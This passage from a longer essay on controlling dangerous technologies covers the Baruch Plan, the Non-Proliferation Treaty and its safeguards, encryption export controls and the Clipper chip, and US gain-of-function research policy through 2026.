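President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to negotiate, and Baruch presented the American plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but changed the enforcement. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had deliberately said nothing about punishment, to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch considered punishment the central issue. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift and certain penalties that no great power could veto. He argued that there would be no time for long debates, since a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months.

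Baruch also said that the control system would have to be working, with penalties in place, before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons, and only then discuss how to make sure that everyone obeyed. He also refused to give up the veto.

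Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans were still armed. The Americans would have had to disarm under Gromyko's plan with no way to check whether the Soviet Union had secretly built a bomb. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. His charge was fairly accurate about the plan's early years but unfair about where it would end.

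A more generous offer would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts from Soviet cables that Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In late 1946 he approved a call for international inspection, but the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The American government considered no concessions on the overall proposal. In the commission's final vote, on 31 December 1946, ten members supported Baruch's plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan had no prospect of getting past the Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

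Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined" because distrust, clashing interests and incompatible expectations would each have made agreement hard. They also warn against concluding much from one case's outcome. They find it more striking that the United States seriously considered giving up its monopoly, although some officials supported the idea cynically.

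### The bargain that replaced it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968 and which took effect in 1970, accepts most of what the 1946 consultants had rejected. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its civilian nuclear work. In return, it keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, which in practice has included enriching uranium. The five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. But the reference entry *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* points out that the inspections cover only the other members. Any member can leave on three months' notice.

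The treaty restricts the technology to a few holders and promises a ban for everyone without setting a date. It also leaves the dangerous plants under national control, and Barnard and colleagues had called the chances of safety under such an arrangement "hopeless".

### How inspectors account for material

Inspectors check nuclear material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each plant and period they take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and subtract what is left at the end:

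material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material would ideally be zero, but it never is, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. The IAEA compares this difference with a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that a first bomb could be made. For plutonium, this is 8 kg.

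The method works well for countable objects such as fuel rods, but much less well at a plant that handles plutonium in solution. Suppose such a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its yearly balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only when it reaches about 3.3 times the standard error. That is roughly 260 kg, or more than thirty significant quantities. More frequent stocktaking reduces the amount that could go unnoticed, and inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and operating records, but the calculation shows why the consultants of 1946 did not want to police lawful plants by audit alone.

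Inspectors can still catch a lie if their measurements are good. In 1992 North Korea told inspectors that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams. The inspectors' chemical analysis showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it admitted.

The worst failures have occurred in places that inspectors never visited. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret weapons programme. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how this discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access in the countries that accept it.

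### Why material is the chokepoint

Inspectors concentrate on fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in which a bomb's chain reaction takes place. As Allison and Herzog explain, making it usually requires large plants or gives off traces that outsiders can detect, whereas a country can do the final work on a weapon in small laboratories. People can also learn how a bomb works in many ways, and governments cannot take that knowledge back.

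American officials had evidence of this by 1967. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry about which country would get the bomb next. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers, but had to put every question to their supervisors in writing, so that the supervisors' reactions would not give anything away. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has declassified about the experiment.

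The laboratory had expected the experiment to take a year. It took about three years and three person-years of the physicists' work. They chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was more interesting. Dobson later recalled being told that their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The bomb would have been too large for a missile but small enough for a truck.

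This is good evidence that secrecy about the design was a weak barrier, with some qualifications. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the experiment's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known, and they never built anything. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a post on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, argues that the paper design was insignificant compared with the work of producing the fissile material and then making and assembling the parts without dying.

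The experiment's cost estimate supports him. The plants to supply the plutonium would have cost about $60 million at the time, plus $10 million a year to run, and would have needed several hundred staff and 100 tons of uranium. Although three people could produce the design, only a government, or a group with similar resources, could produce the plutonium.

The chokepoint may limit who can build nuclear weapons for less time in future than it has so far. Allison and Herzog worry that 3D printing could make it easier to hide the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and that AI could replace scarce experts. They model the difference between a proliferator's ability to hide and the world's ability to detect. In the model, hiding improves steadily, while detection improves in jumps after a crisis, as it did after Iraq. But they chose the starting scores, 20 for hiding and 50 for detection, by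 judgement, and they present the model as a way to organise the question rather than a forecast. Montgomery, a sceptic they cite, thinks states may struggle to adopt new technologies in their nuclear programmes, as many struggled with older ones.

### The record

At a press conference in March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 might have them by the 1970s, and at one point he said as many as 25. In 2026, nine countries have them: the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

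Six countries had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, if Israel is included, as is usually assumed. Only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built them since. South Africa later dismantled its six finished bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had returned the Soviet warheads on their soil to Russia. Around thirty countries have at least explored building a bomb, including Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil and Libya, and most of them stopped early.

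Kennedy's numbers were a warning, perhaps a deliberately alarming one, so the fact that fewer countries acquired nuclear weapons proves little by itself. Still, the number of nuclear-armed countries grew only from four to nine in over sixty years, which is slow for a technology from the 1940s.

North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the treaty in 1985 and obstructed the inspectors after they caught it cheating in 1992. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel and reactors, but it announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given more than a decade of warning, but other governments found no response they considered worth the risk of war.

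Countries can also get around controls on nuclear material by buying the technology to make it. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a Dutch company where he had worked. He used them for Pakistan's bomb, then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through middlemen in several countries until he was exposed in 2003 and 2004. Libya also bought a weapon design from him, but it had set up only a few small groups of test centrifuges when it gave up its program in 2003. It had the documents and plenty of money, but not enough people who could make the machines work.

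### How much credit the treaty deserves

Countries that don't want nuclear weapons have little reason to refuse to sign a treaty against having them. A simple comparison of members with non-members would therefore make even a useless treaty look effective.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how willing each country was to commit to treaties in general, and adjusted for that when comparing members with non-members. Members were still clearly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a raw comparison, but a country's general willingness to commit to treaties is only a rough guide to whether its government wanted a bomb in a given year.

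Other research gives more weight to American power. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that countries under a nuclear ally's protection were less likely to seek their own weapons. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains why sanctions can look ineffective even when they work. Governments that depend on the United States expect sanctions to hurt them if they start a weapons programme, so they don't start one. Sanctions are therefore imposed mostly on countries such as North Korea, which have little to lose and rarely stop their programmes in response.

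In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans argues that few leaders have truly wanted the bomb, because wanting it takes an unusual mixture of national pride and fear of an enemy. If he is right, some countries would have held back even without restrictions.

These explanations are hard to separate because they depend on each other. The treaty gives allies a reason to object and inspectors a right to look, but a violation would have few consequences without a powerful state willing to act. The treaty probably helped, though it seems unlikely that it would have done nearly as well alone. The lack of interest in nuclear weapons also makes them easier to restrict than a technology that most governments and companies want for its everyday profits.

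### What the restriction costs

The treaty's most visible drawback is that it treats countries unequally. It lets five countries keep weapons that every other member must renounce, and more than half a century later those five still have them. The treaty also does little about the largest danger. The United States and Russia own nearly nine in ten of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, so a nuclear war big enough to threaten civilisation would most likely involve at least one country that the treaty allows to be armed.

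States have also used military force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over a nuclear programme that, it turned out, no longer existed. The invasion is close to the danger that the unilateralist's curse poses in enforcement, which is that a state that overestimates a threat may act on its own.

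Iran has made this problem acute. It belongs to the treaty but hid enrichment work from inspectors until opponents of its government exposed it in 2002. In 2015 it accepted tight limits in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, far beyond what ordinary power reactors need. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities. The IAEA estimated that Iran had by then accumulated about 440 kg of this uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The bombing damaged the plants but also disrupted inspections, and by that autumn the agency could no longer verify where the uranium was.

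After a further war with Iran, the dispute then prevented the treaty's review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, from agreeing on a final document. Diplomats told Arms Control Today (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the American delegation insisted on wording that faulted Iran. Iran refused it, and objected that the final draft had dropped a condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on facilities under inspection. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also ended without an agreed document.

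Iran was one obstacle, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. The failed draft was modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), it mostly reaffirmed commitments from 1995, 2000 and 2010. The treaty remains in force without an agreed document, and Iran attended as a member. But three failures in a row suggest that members now agree on little beyond keeping the treaty.

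A government deciding whether to build a bomb may conclude from other countries' experience that nuclear weapons deter attack. Libya gave up its nuclear programme, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. Ukraine gave up the warheads on its soil, though it had never controlled their launch codes, and Russia later invaded it. North Korea kept its weapons, and nobody has attacked it.

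### Whether more nuclear states would be safer

The preamble to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* states that proliferation would seriously increase the danger of nuclear war (UNODA). The political scientist Kenneth Waltz denied this in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981).

Waltz argued that leaders start wars when they expect to gain more than they lose, and that they often misjudge the odds. In his view, nuclear weapons make misjudgement harder, because nobody can overlook the prospect of losing several cities. Even a small arsenal deters if some of it would survive an attack, so new nuclear states don't have to race to match their rivals. He thought leaders of poor or undemocratic countries want to survive as much as American presidents do. Waltz favoured a slow spread, which would give each new holder time to adjust. In 2012 he argued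 that an Iranian bomb would make the Middle East more stable by balancing Israel's.

If this is right, counting holders overstates the risk, because each one would become less likely to cause a catastrophe as others armed themselves. But the number of possible conflicts rises faster than the number of states. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, while Kennedy's 25 would form 300. Most pairs have no quarrel, so the risk would not rise in proportion, but deterrence would have to hold between many more rivals.

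Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995), answered that the organisations that control nuclear weapons do not behave like one careful person. Military officers may favour striking a rival before it can arm and neglect the expensive work of protecting their own missiles. Where civilians have little authority over the army, there may be nobody to correct the officers. Complex systems also fail in ways nobody planned for.

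One of Sagan's examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the signal for war to sound instead, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. Sagan saw little reason to expect new nuclear states to do better than the richest and most experienced one.

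Sagan and Waltz could both cite the 1999 war between India and Pakistan as support for their views. The year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir at Kargil, and hundreds of soldiers died on each side. Sagan saw an army taking a reckless gamble under the protection of its new nuclear weapons, while Waltz saw both governments keeping the fighting small.

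The wider record does not settle the matter either. In the 77 years since a second country got the bomb, nobody has used one in war. If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 0.9%, the odds of avoiding one over those 77 years would have been about even, as would the odds for the next 77. Waltz's argument requires a far lower risk, which the absence of a war so far cannot establish. Sagan is more convincing about accidents, since the close calls happened and more arsenals create more opportunities for them. Waltz is more convincing about leaders' caution, at least once a war would put their own cities at risk.

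His argument also applies only to holders with cities to lose, and a terrorist group may have none. Selden, who looked back on the Nth Country Experiment after the attacks of September 2001, thought such a group could certainly build a bomb if it had enough skill and resources. The main safeguard against that threat is still control of plutonium and enriched uranium, and every new nuclear state adds to the stocks that need guarding.

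## Strong encryption

Opponents of technology controls cite strong encryption more than any other case. It scrambles a message so well that nobody can read it without the right key, even with a government's computers. The United States tried to contain it for most of the 1990s. Governments feared its spread because they rely on reading the messages of foreign armies, spies and criminals.

The feared harm was serious but did not threaten human survival. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals court ruling on the controls, quotes a State Department official who warned that encryption could hide foreign military communications and help terrorists and drug smugglers. Countries can survive that. The United States never tried as hard as it could have to contain encryption, since Americans remained free to make, buy and use any cipher at home. It might have gone much further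 against something that could kill billions. Leaks were also tolerable, unlike with Bostrom's easy nukes, because each foreigner who got hold of a strong cipher only left the intelligence agencies unable to read some messages. Although the episode is good evidence of how hard it is to contain software, it is poor evidence on whether containing something deadlier would be worth the effort.

### Rules written for weapons

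American law classed encryption as a munition, subject to the same rules as rocket launchers. Companies needed a State Department licence to export any product that contained it. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that even offering free encryption software for download required an arms licence. Matt Blaze was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time.

Companies could more easily get permission to export weak versions. A key is a string of bits, and in an ordinary cipher each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Exported web browsers typically used 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. DES, the standard American cipher of the time, had 56-bit keys, so there were 65,536 times as many possible keys. Browsers also use a method called RSA to agree on a secret key. Its limit was 512 bits, because RSA keys need to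 be much longer for the same strength. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), officials considered such keys strong enough for everyday use, but the US government could break them.

The government also threatened individuals with prosecution. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email and files, which spread over the internet in 1991. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether this was an illegal arms export, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The threat of prosecution deterred others, including Peter Junger, a law professor who told the courts that he had held back some of his work for fear of breaking the rules.

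### The Clipper chip

Export rules did not restrict encryption inside the United States. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed an alternative called the Clipper chip. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to it and agreed to buy many of the new devices at over $1,000 each.

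The government announced Clipper in April 1993. It offered the public a strong cipher, with 80-bit keys, that companies could export freely. In return, the government kept a way in, through an arrangement called key escrow:

1. Each chip had its own permanent key. Two agencies each held one part of a copy, and neither part was any use alone.
2. For each call, the two devices agreed on a temporary key and encrypted the conversation with it.
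3. The chip also encrypted the temporary key with its permanent key, and sent the result along with the call and its serial number.
4. Police with a warrant could record all this, give the serial number to the two agencies, combine the two parts of the permanent key and so recover the temporary key.

In 1994 Blaze tested a card the NSA had given him that used the same system. He found that the check meant to enforce the arrangement was so weak that a user could encrypt with the strong cipher while sending access data that looked valid but was useless to the police. The *New York Times* ran the story at the top of its front page. NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, replied that the system still met its basic design objective and that companies were free not to use it.

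That freedom made the flaw less important, but it also made the scheme less useful, because criminals had little reason to choose a telephone that the police had announced they could tap. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a better check. A growing database of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target for thieves. Clipper also needed special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. Only AT&T ever made a full product with it.

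### How encryption got out

Encryption was very hard to contain because people could publish it as text. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book. Export rules issued in late 1996 exempted printed code but covered the same code on a floppy disk. The government did, however, reserve the right to restrict print that was easy to scan. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed edition of a newer version of PGP and put a working copy online.

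The United States also had no monopoly on strong encryption. From 1992 PGP used a cipher designed in Zurich, and when the American government held an open competition to replace DES, two Belgians designed the winning cipher. The export rules usually made an exception for software already available from foreign sources, but not for encryption. American companies therefore could not sell abroad what their foreign competitors could.

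Industry had strong reasons to object, since online shopping and banking need encryption that customers can trust. Its public complaints probably understated its opposition. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that companies had an incentive to keep quiet because they depended on the regulators for licences.

### What the courts did and did not settle

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a program whose code fits on fewer than four printed pages. It turned a one-way hash function, a common kind of formula that anyone could export, into an encryption system. He wrote it partly to show that it was absurd to control encryption but not hash functions. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export the code, an English version of its instructions or his academic paper about it. The department later dropped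 its claim over the paper.

Bernstein sued in February 1995. A federal district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and then that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional. In November 1996, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, according to the American news outlet SAN (2026). In August 1997, the judge struck down the new rules too.

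On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, applications referred to the President had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The majority called its holding narrow. It did not say that all software is speech, and it left open the status of object code, the form a computer runs. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool, since most people who obtain it want to encrypt messages and have no interest in the ideas it expresses.

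The Ninth Circuit withdrew this ruling on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government then loosened the rules, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein (2003) reported in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* that the district judge eventually dismissed the suit because the government had promised not to enforce several parts of the new regulations against researchers like him. She did not decide whether those regulations were constitutional.

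In Junger's case, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules violated that protection. The courts therefore never settled whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption code. They also have not tested whether AI model weights are protected speech.

The main liberalisation came in January 2000, when new rules let companies export strong mass-market encryption to most countries without applying for a licence each time, and let people publish source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuits increased the pressure, but the government changed the rules before it had lost a final court ruling, so competition and commercial demand were probably a large part of the reason.

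The policy delayed the spread of strong encryption more than its critics usually admit. Blaze says that the threat of being refused a licence discouraged companies from putting strong encryption in their products and standards while engineers were building the foundations of the web. But the policy mostly delayed ordinary customers, since anyone who wanted to hide from the American government could download PGP. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the restriction was badly targeted.

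### What the weak ciphers cost later

The weakened ciphers outlasted the rules that had made companies use them. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two first agree on a cipher, and in 2015 many websites still accepted the export versions. That March, researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker force some connections to use the old 512-bit RSA keys, which by then could be broken without the resources of a government.

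Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet on 3 March and found that 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust accepted the weak keys. So did 26.3% of all secure web servers, and 9.6% of those at the million most popular domains. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Attack of the week* (2015) that the vulnerable sites included those of the White House and the NSA. Within a week, operators had fixed most of the vulnerable servers with trusted certificates, which reduced the share of trusted servers at risk to 6.5%. A year later it was 1.8%, according to Adrian (2016) in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*.

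In May 2015, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues published Logjam, a similar attack on the export version of Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys. It initially affected 8.4% of the million most popular domains, 3.4% of trusted websites, and 14.8% of the servers using a common form of encryption for sending mail.

These figures show how many servers were exposed, not how many were attacked. FREAK also worked only on browsers with certain bugs, and operators could have switched off the export ciphers years earlier. Still, the weak ciphers existed only because of the export limits, which were meant to let the US government read foreigners' messages. Fifteen years after the limits were repealed, the ciphers were putting Americans at risk from anyone with enough computing power.

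### What investigators have lost

Police and intelligence agencies did lose something, though it is hard to say how much. Blaze found that in the yearly US figures on legal wiretaps, investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases in 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. He attributes this to investigators adapting, since the readable message or its key is usually on some computer they can access by other means.

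The wiretap figures are weaker evidence than they seem. WhatsApp did not finish introducing end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, until 2016. The figures leave out locked phones, and police might not request wiretaps they expect to fail. They also don't cover foreign intelligence, which was the main reason for the export controls.

The best-known investigation that encryption has hindered followed a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI got a court order requiring Apple to help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped its demand in March 2016 after an outside party found a way in. This fits Blaze's explanation, but police forces could hardly afford to do the same for every locked phone.

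### The dispute in Britain and the European Union

British law allows the government to order a company to remain able to provide customers' data when investigators have a warrant. Early in 2025 Britain reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups anywhere in the world. In February Apple responded by ceasing to offer new British users Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts backups, photos and notes end to end. iMessage remained encrypted.

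Britain dropped this demand after American objections, then issued another that covered only British users. Apple is challenging the new order. According to Singh's *Apple vs UK Government*, the government says it needs such powers to investigate serious crimes, including terrorism and child sexual abuse. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, because companies generally aren't allowed to reveal that they have received an order. In November 2026 a tribunal ruled that the government must at least confirm the existence of its order to Apple. TechRadar expects the final hearing on whether such orders are lawful in 2027 (*'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*).

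The European Union has moved the other way. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that critics call Chat Control. It would let authorities order messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that the orders could have applied to services with end-to-end encryption. A company cannot read those messages in transit, so it would probably have to scan them on the user's device before encryption. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to exclude encrypted services. In October 2025 Denmark, then chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed dropping the compulsory orders.

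A temporary EU law that let companies voluntarily scan messages lapsed in April 2026. The EU revived it in July, to run until April 2028, but the revived law excluded end-to-end encrypted messages and scanning on the user's device, according to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*. A permanent law is still under negotiation. By 1 December, negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about whether companies could look for previously unknown images and for grooming, and whether a judge would have to approve scanning particular suspects.

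### The missing chokepoint

The United States put encryption and nuclear weapons under similar export laws, but encryption needs no scarce material like plutonium, and anyone with an ordinary computer can copy it for almost nothing. Capable suppliers in many countries could provide it even if every American company obeyed the rules. It also had a huge legitimate market, so each year of control cost more and gave more people a reason to oppose it.

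A restriction can work even when demand is large. Demand for advanced chips is also large, but governments can restrict them by controlling access to ASML's machines. Encryption had no such bottleneck in the 1990s. Britain has since found a partial one in Apple, which can switch off a feature for a whole country. But this mostly affects people who rely on the services that came with their phones. Someone with a strong reason to hide their files can still encrypt them with other software before uploading them.

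## Pathogen research and synthetic DNA

Encryption escaped control because it could be shared as text. Anyone can also download the genome sequences of many dangerous viruses, but turning a sequence into a working virus takes skill, money and physical DNA. Laboratories in dozens of countries already have much of the skill. Governments have therefore tried to restrict dangerous biology by limiting what scientists publish, which experiments public money pays for, and what DNA companies sell.

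More is at stake than with encryption. The 1918 flu killed perhaps 50 million people. A virus that spread as easily but killed most of the people it infected could kill more than 15% of humanity, which is Bostrom's threshold.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed nearly 60% of the roughly 600 people with laboratory-confirmed infections. The true death rate is probably lower, since mild cases go unnoticed. H5N1 has not caused a pandemic, mainly because it hardly ever passes from one person to another. In 2011 two groups reported versions that passed through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier led one group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both had funding from the US National Institutes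 of Health (NIH).

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, what to do. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Its members thought a copied virus could cause a catastrophe, and Paul Keim, the acting chairman and an anthrax specialist, said he could not think of a scarier pathogen. The board also thought that health officials who needed the details could get them privately.

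Many flu researchers wanted full publication so that people monitoring bird flu could look for the same mutations in the wild. As a concession, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 others agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, a pause that eventually lasted a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu specialists, supported publishing both papers in full.

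On 30 March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised manuscripts made it clearer that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. The board had also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations would help surveillance, and it no longer believed that the papers would immediately enable misuse. Officials had found no workable way to give the details to everyone who needed them and nobody else. Countries such as Indonesia, which had many of the human cases, might also have stopped sharing virus samples if Americans kept the results from them. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this outcome.

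The Dutch government then required an export licence for Fouchier's manuscript, much as the State Department had once required one for Daniel Bernstein's paper on encryption. The Dutch government granted the licence in April, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

Redaction might not have achieved much anyway, since Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. By the time a journal receives a paper, the experiment is over and the virus exists. A government that wants to prevent the experiment has to act earlier, most obviously when researchers apply for grants.

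### From a pause to a ban

Funding conditions are a fairly good way to restrict research in this field. NIH (2026) calls itself the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and its conditions can apply to a laboratory in Rotterdam as well as one in Wisconsin.

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more able to spread through the air among mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began requiring a panel to weigh the risks and benefits before the department funded any project likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The requirement excluded most surveillance and vaccine work, and the panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its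 first five years.

A broader policy followed in May 2024. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that it replaced a short list of dangerous pathogens with broad categories and also covered threats to crops and livestock. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), many more studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal.

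That policy was about to take effect when President Trump ordered its replacement on 5 May 2025. His executive order suspended federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, until a new policy was ready. It also ended funding for this research in countries such as China and Iran. The new policy was due within 120 days, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadline had passed without one and that NIH still appeared to be funding risky virology.

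The new rules arrived more than ten months late, in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. They deny federal money to research that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, if the result could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, letting it infect new hosts, helping it withstand vaccines or drugs, and recreating one that has died out. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* notes that most of these categories appeared in a 2004 American expert report. Earlier policies used such lists to decide what needed review, but this one uses its list to deny funding. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against such experiments, says it would rule out work like Fouchier's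 and Kawaoka's.

Borderline projects go to an independent panel, which should normally answer within 90 days. Scientists must state in writing whether the policy covers their proposals, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which they say it does not. After a violation, a researcher or a whole institution can lose current grants and up to five years of eligibility for new ones.

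Banning privately funded experiments would take new legislation, but the policy requires institutions that receive federal money for life sciences to report them every year. Scientists may not use a federal grant to make a dangerous virus, but the policy doesn't restrict purely computational work, such as designing one on a computer, unless a foreign partner of concern is involved.

Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November 2026. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue their guidance and set up the review panel.

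### What counts as dangerous

Many ordinary experiments could produce one of the seven outcomes. For example, laboratories often adapt a human virus to mice to test drugs, which changes the hosts the virus can infect. Whether the policy bans such work depends on the phrase about serious harm to society. The policy's examples of such harm range from overwhelmed hospitals to trade losses in farming.

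SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. The early evidence points to too strictly. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, says in the same article that the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

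Supporters reply that no list can anticipate everything biologists will try. Under the 2017 process, a narrow definition allowed most risky work to avoid review, which is the outcome they fear. The new panel must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, from which scientists should gradually learn what the rules cover. But that will take years, and a young researcher choosing a subject now may reasonably avoid anything the rules might cover.

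### Whether the experiments are worth the risk

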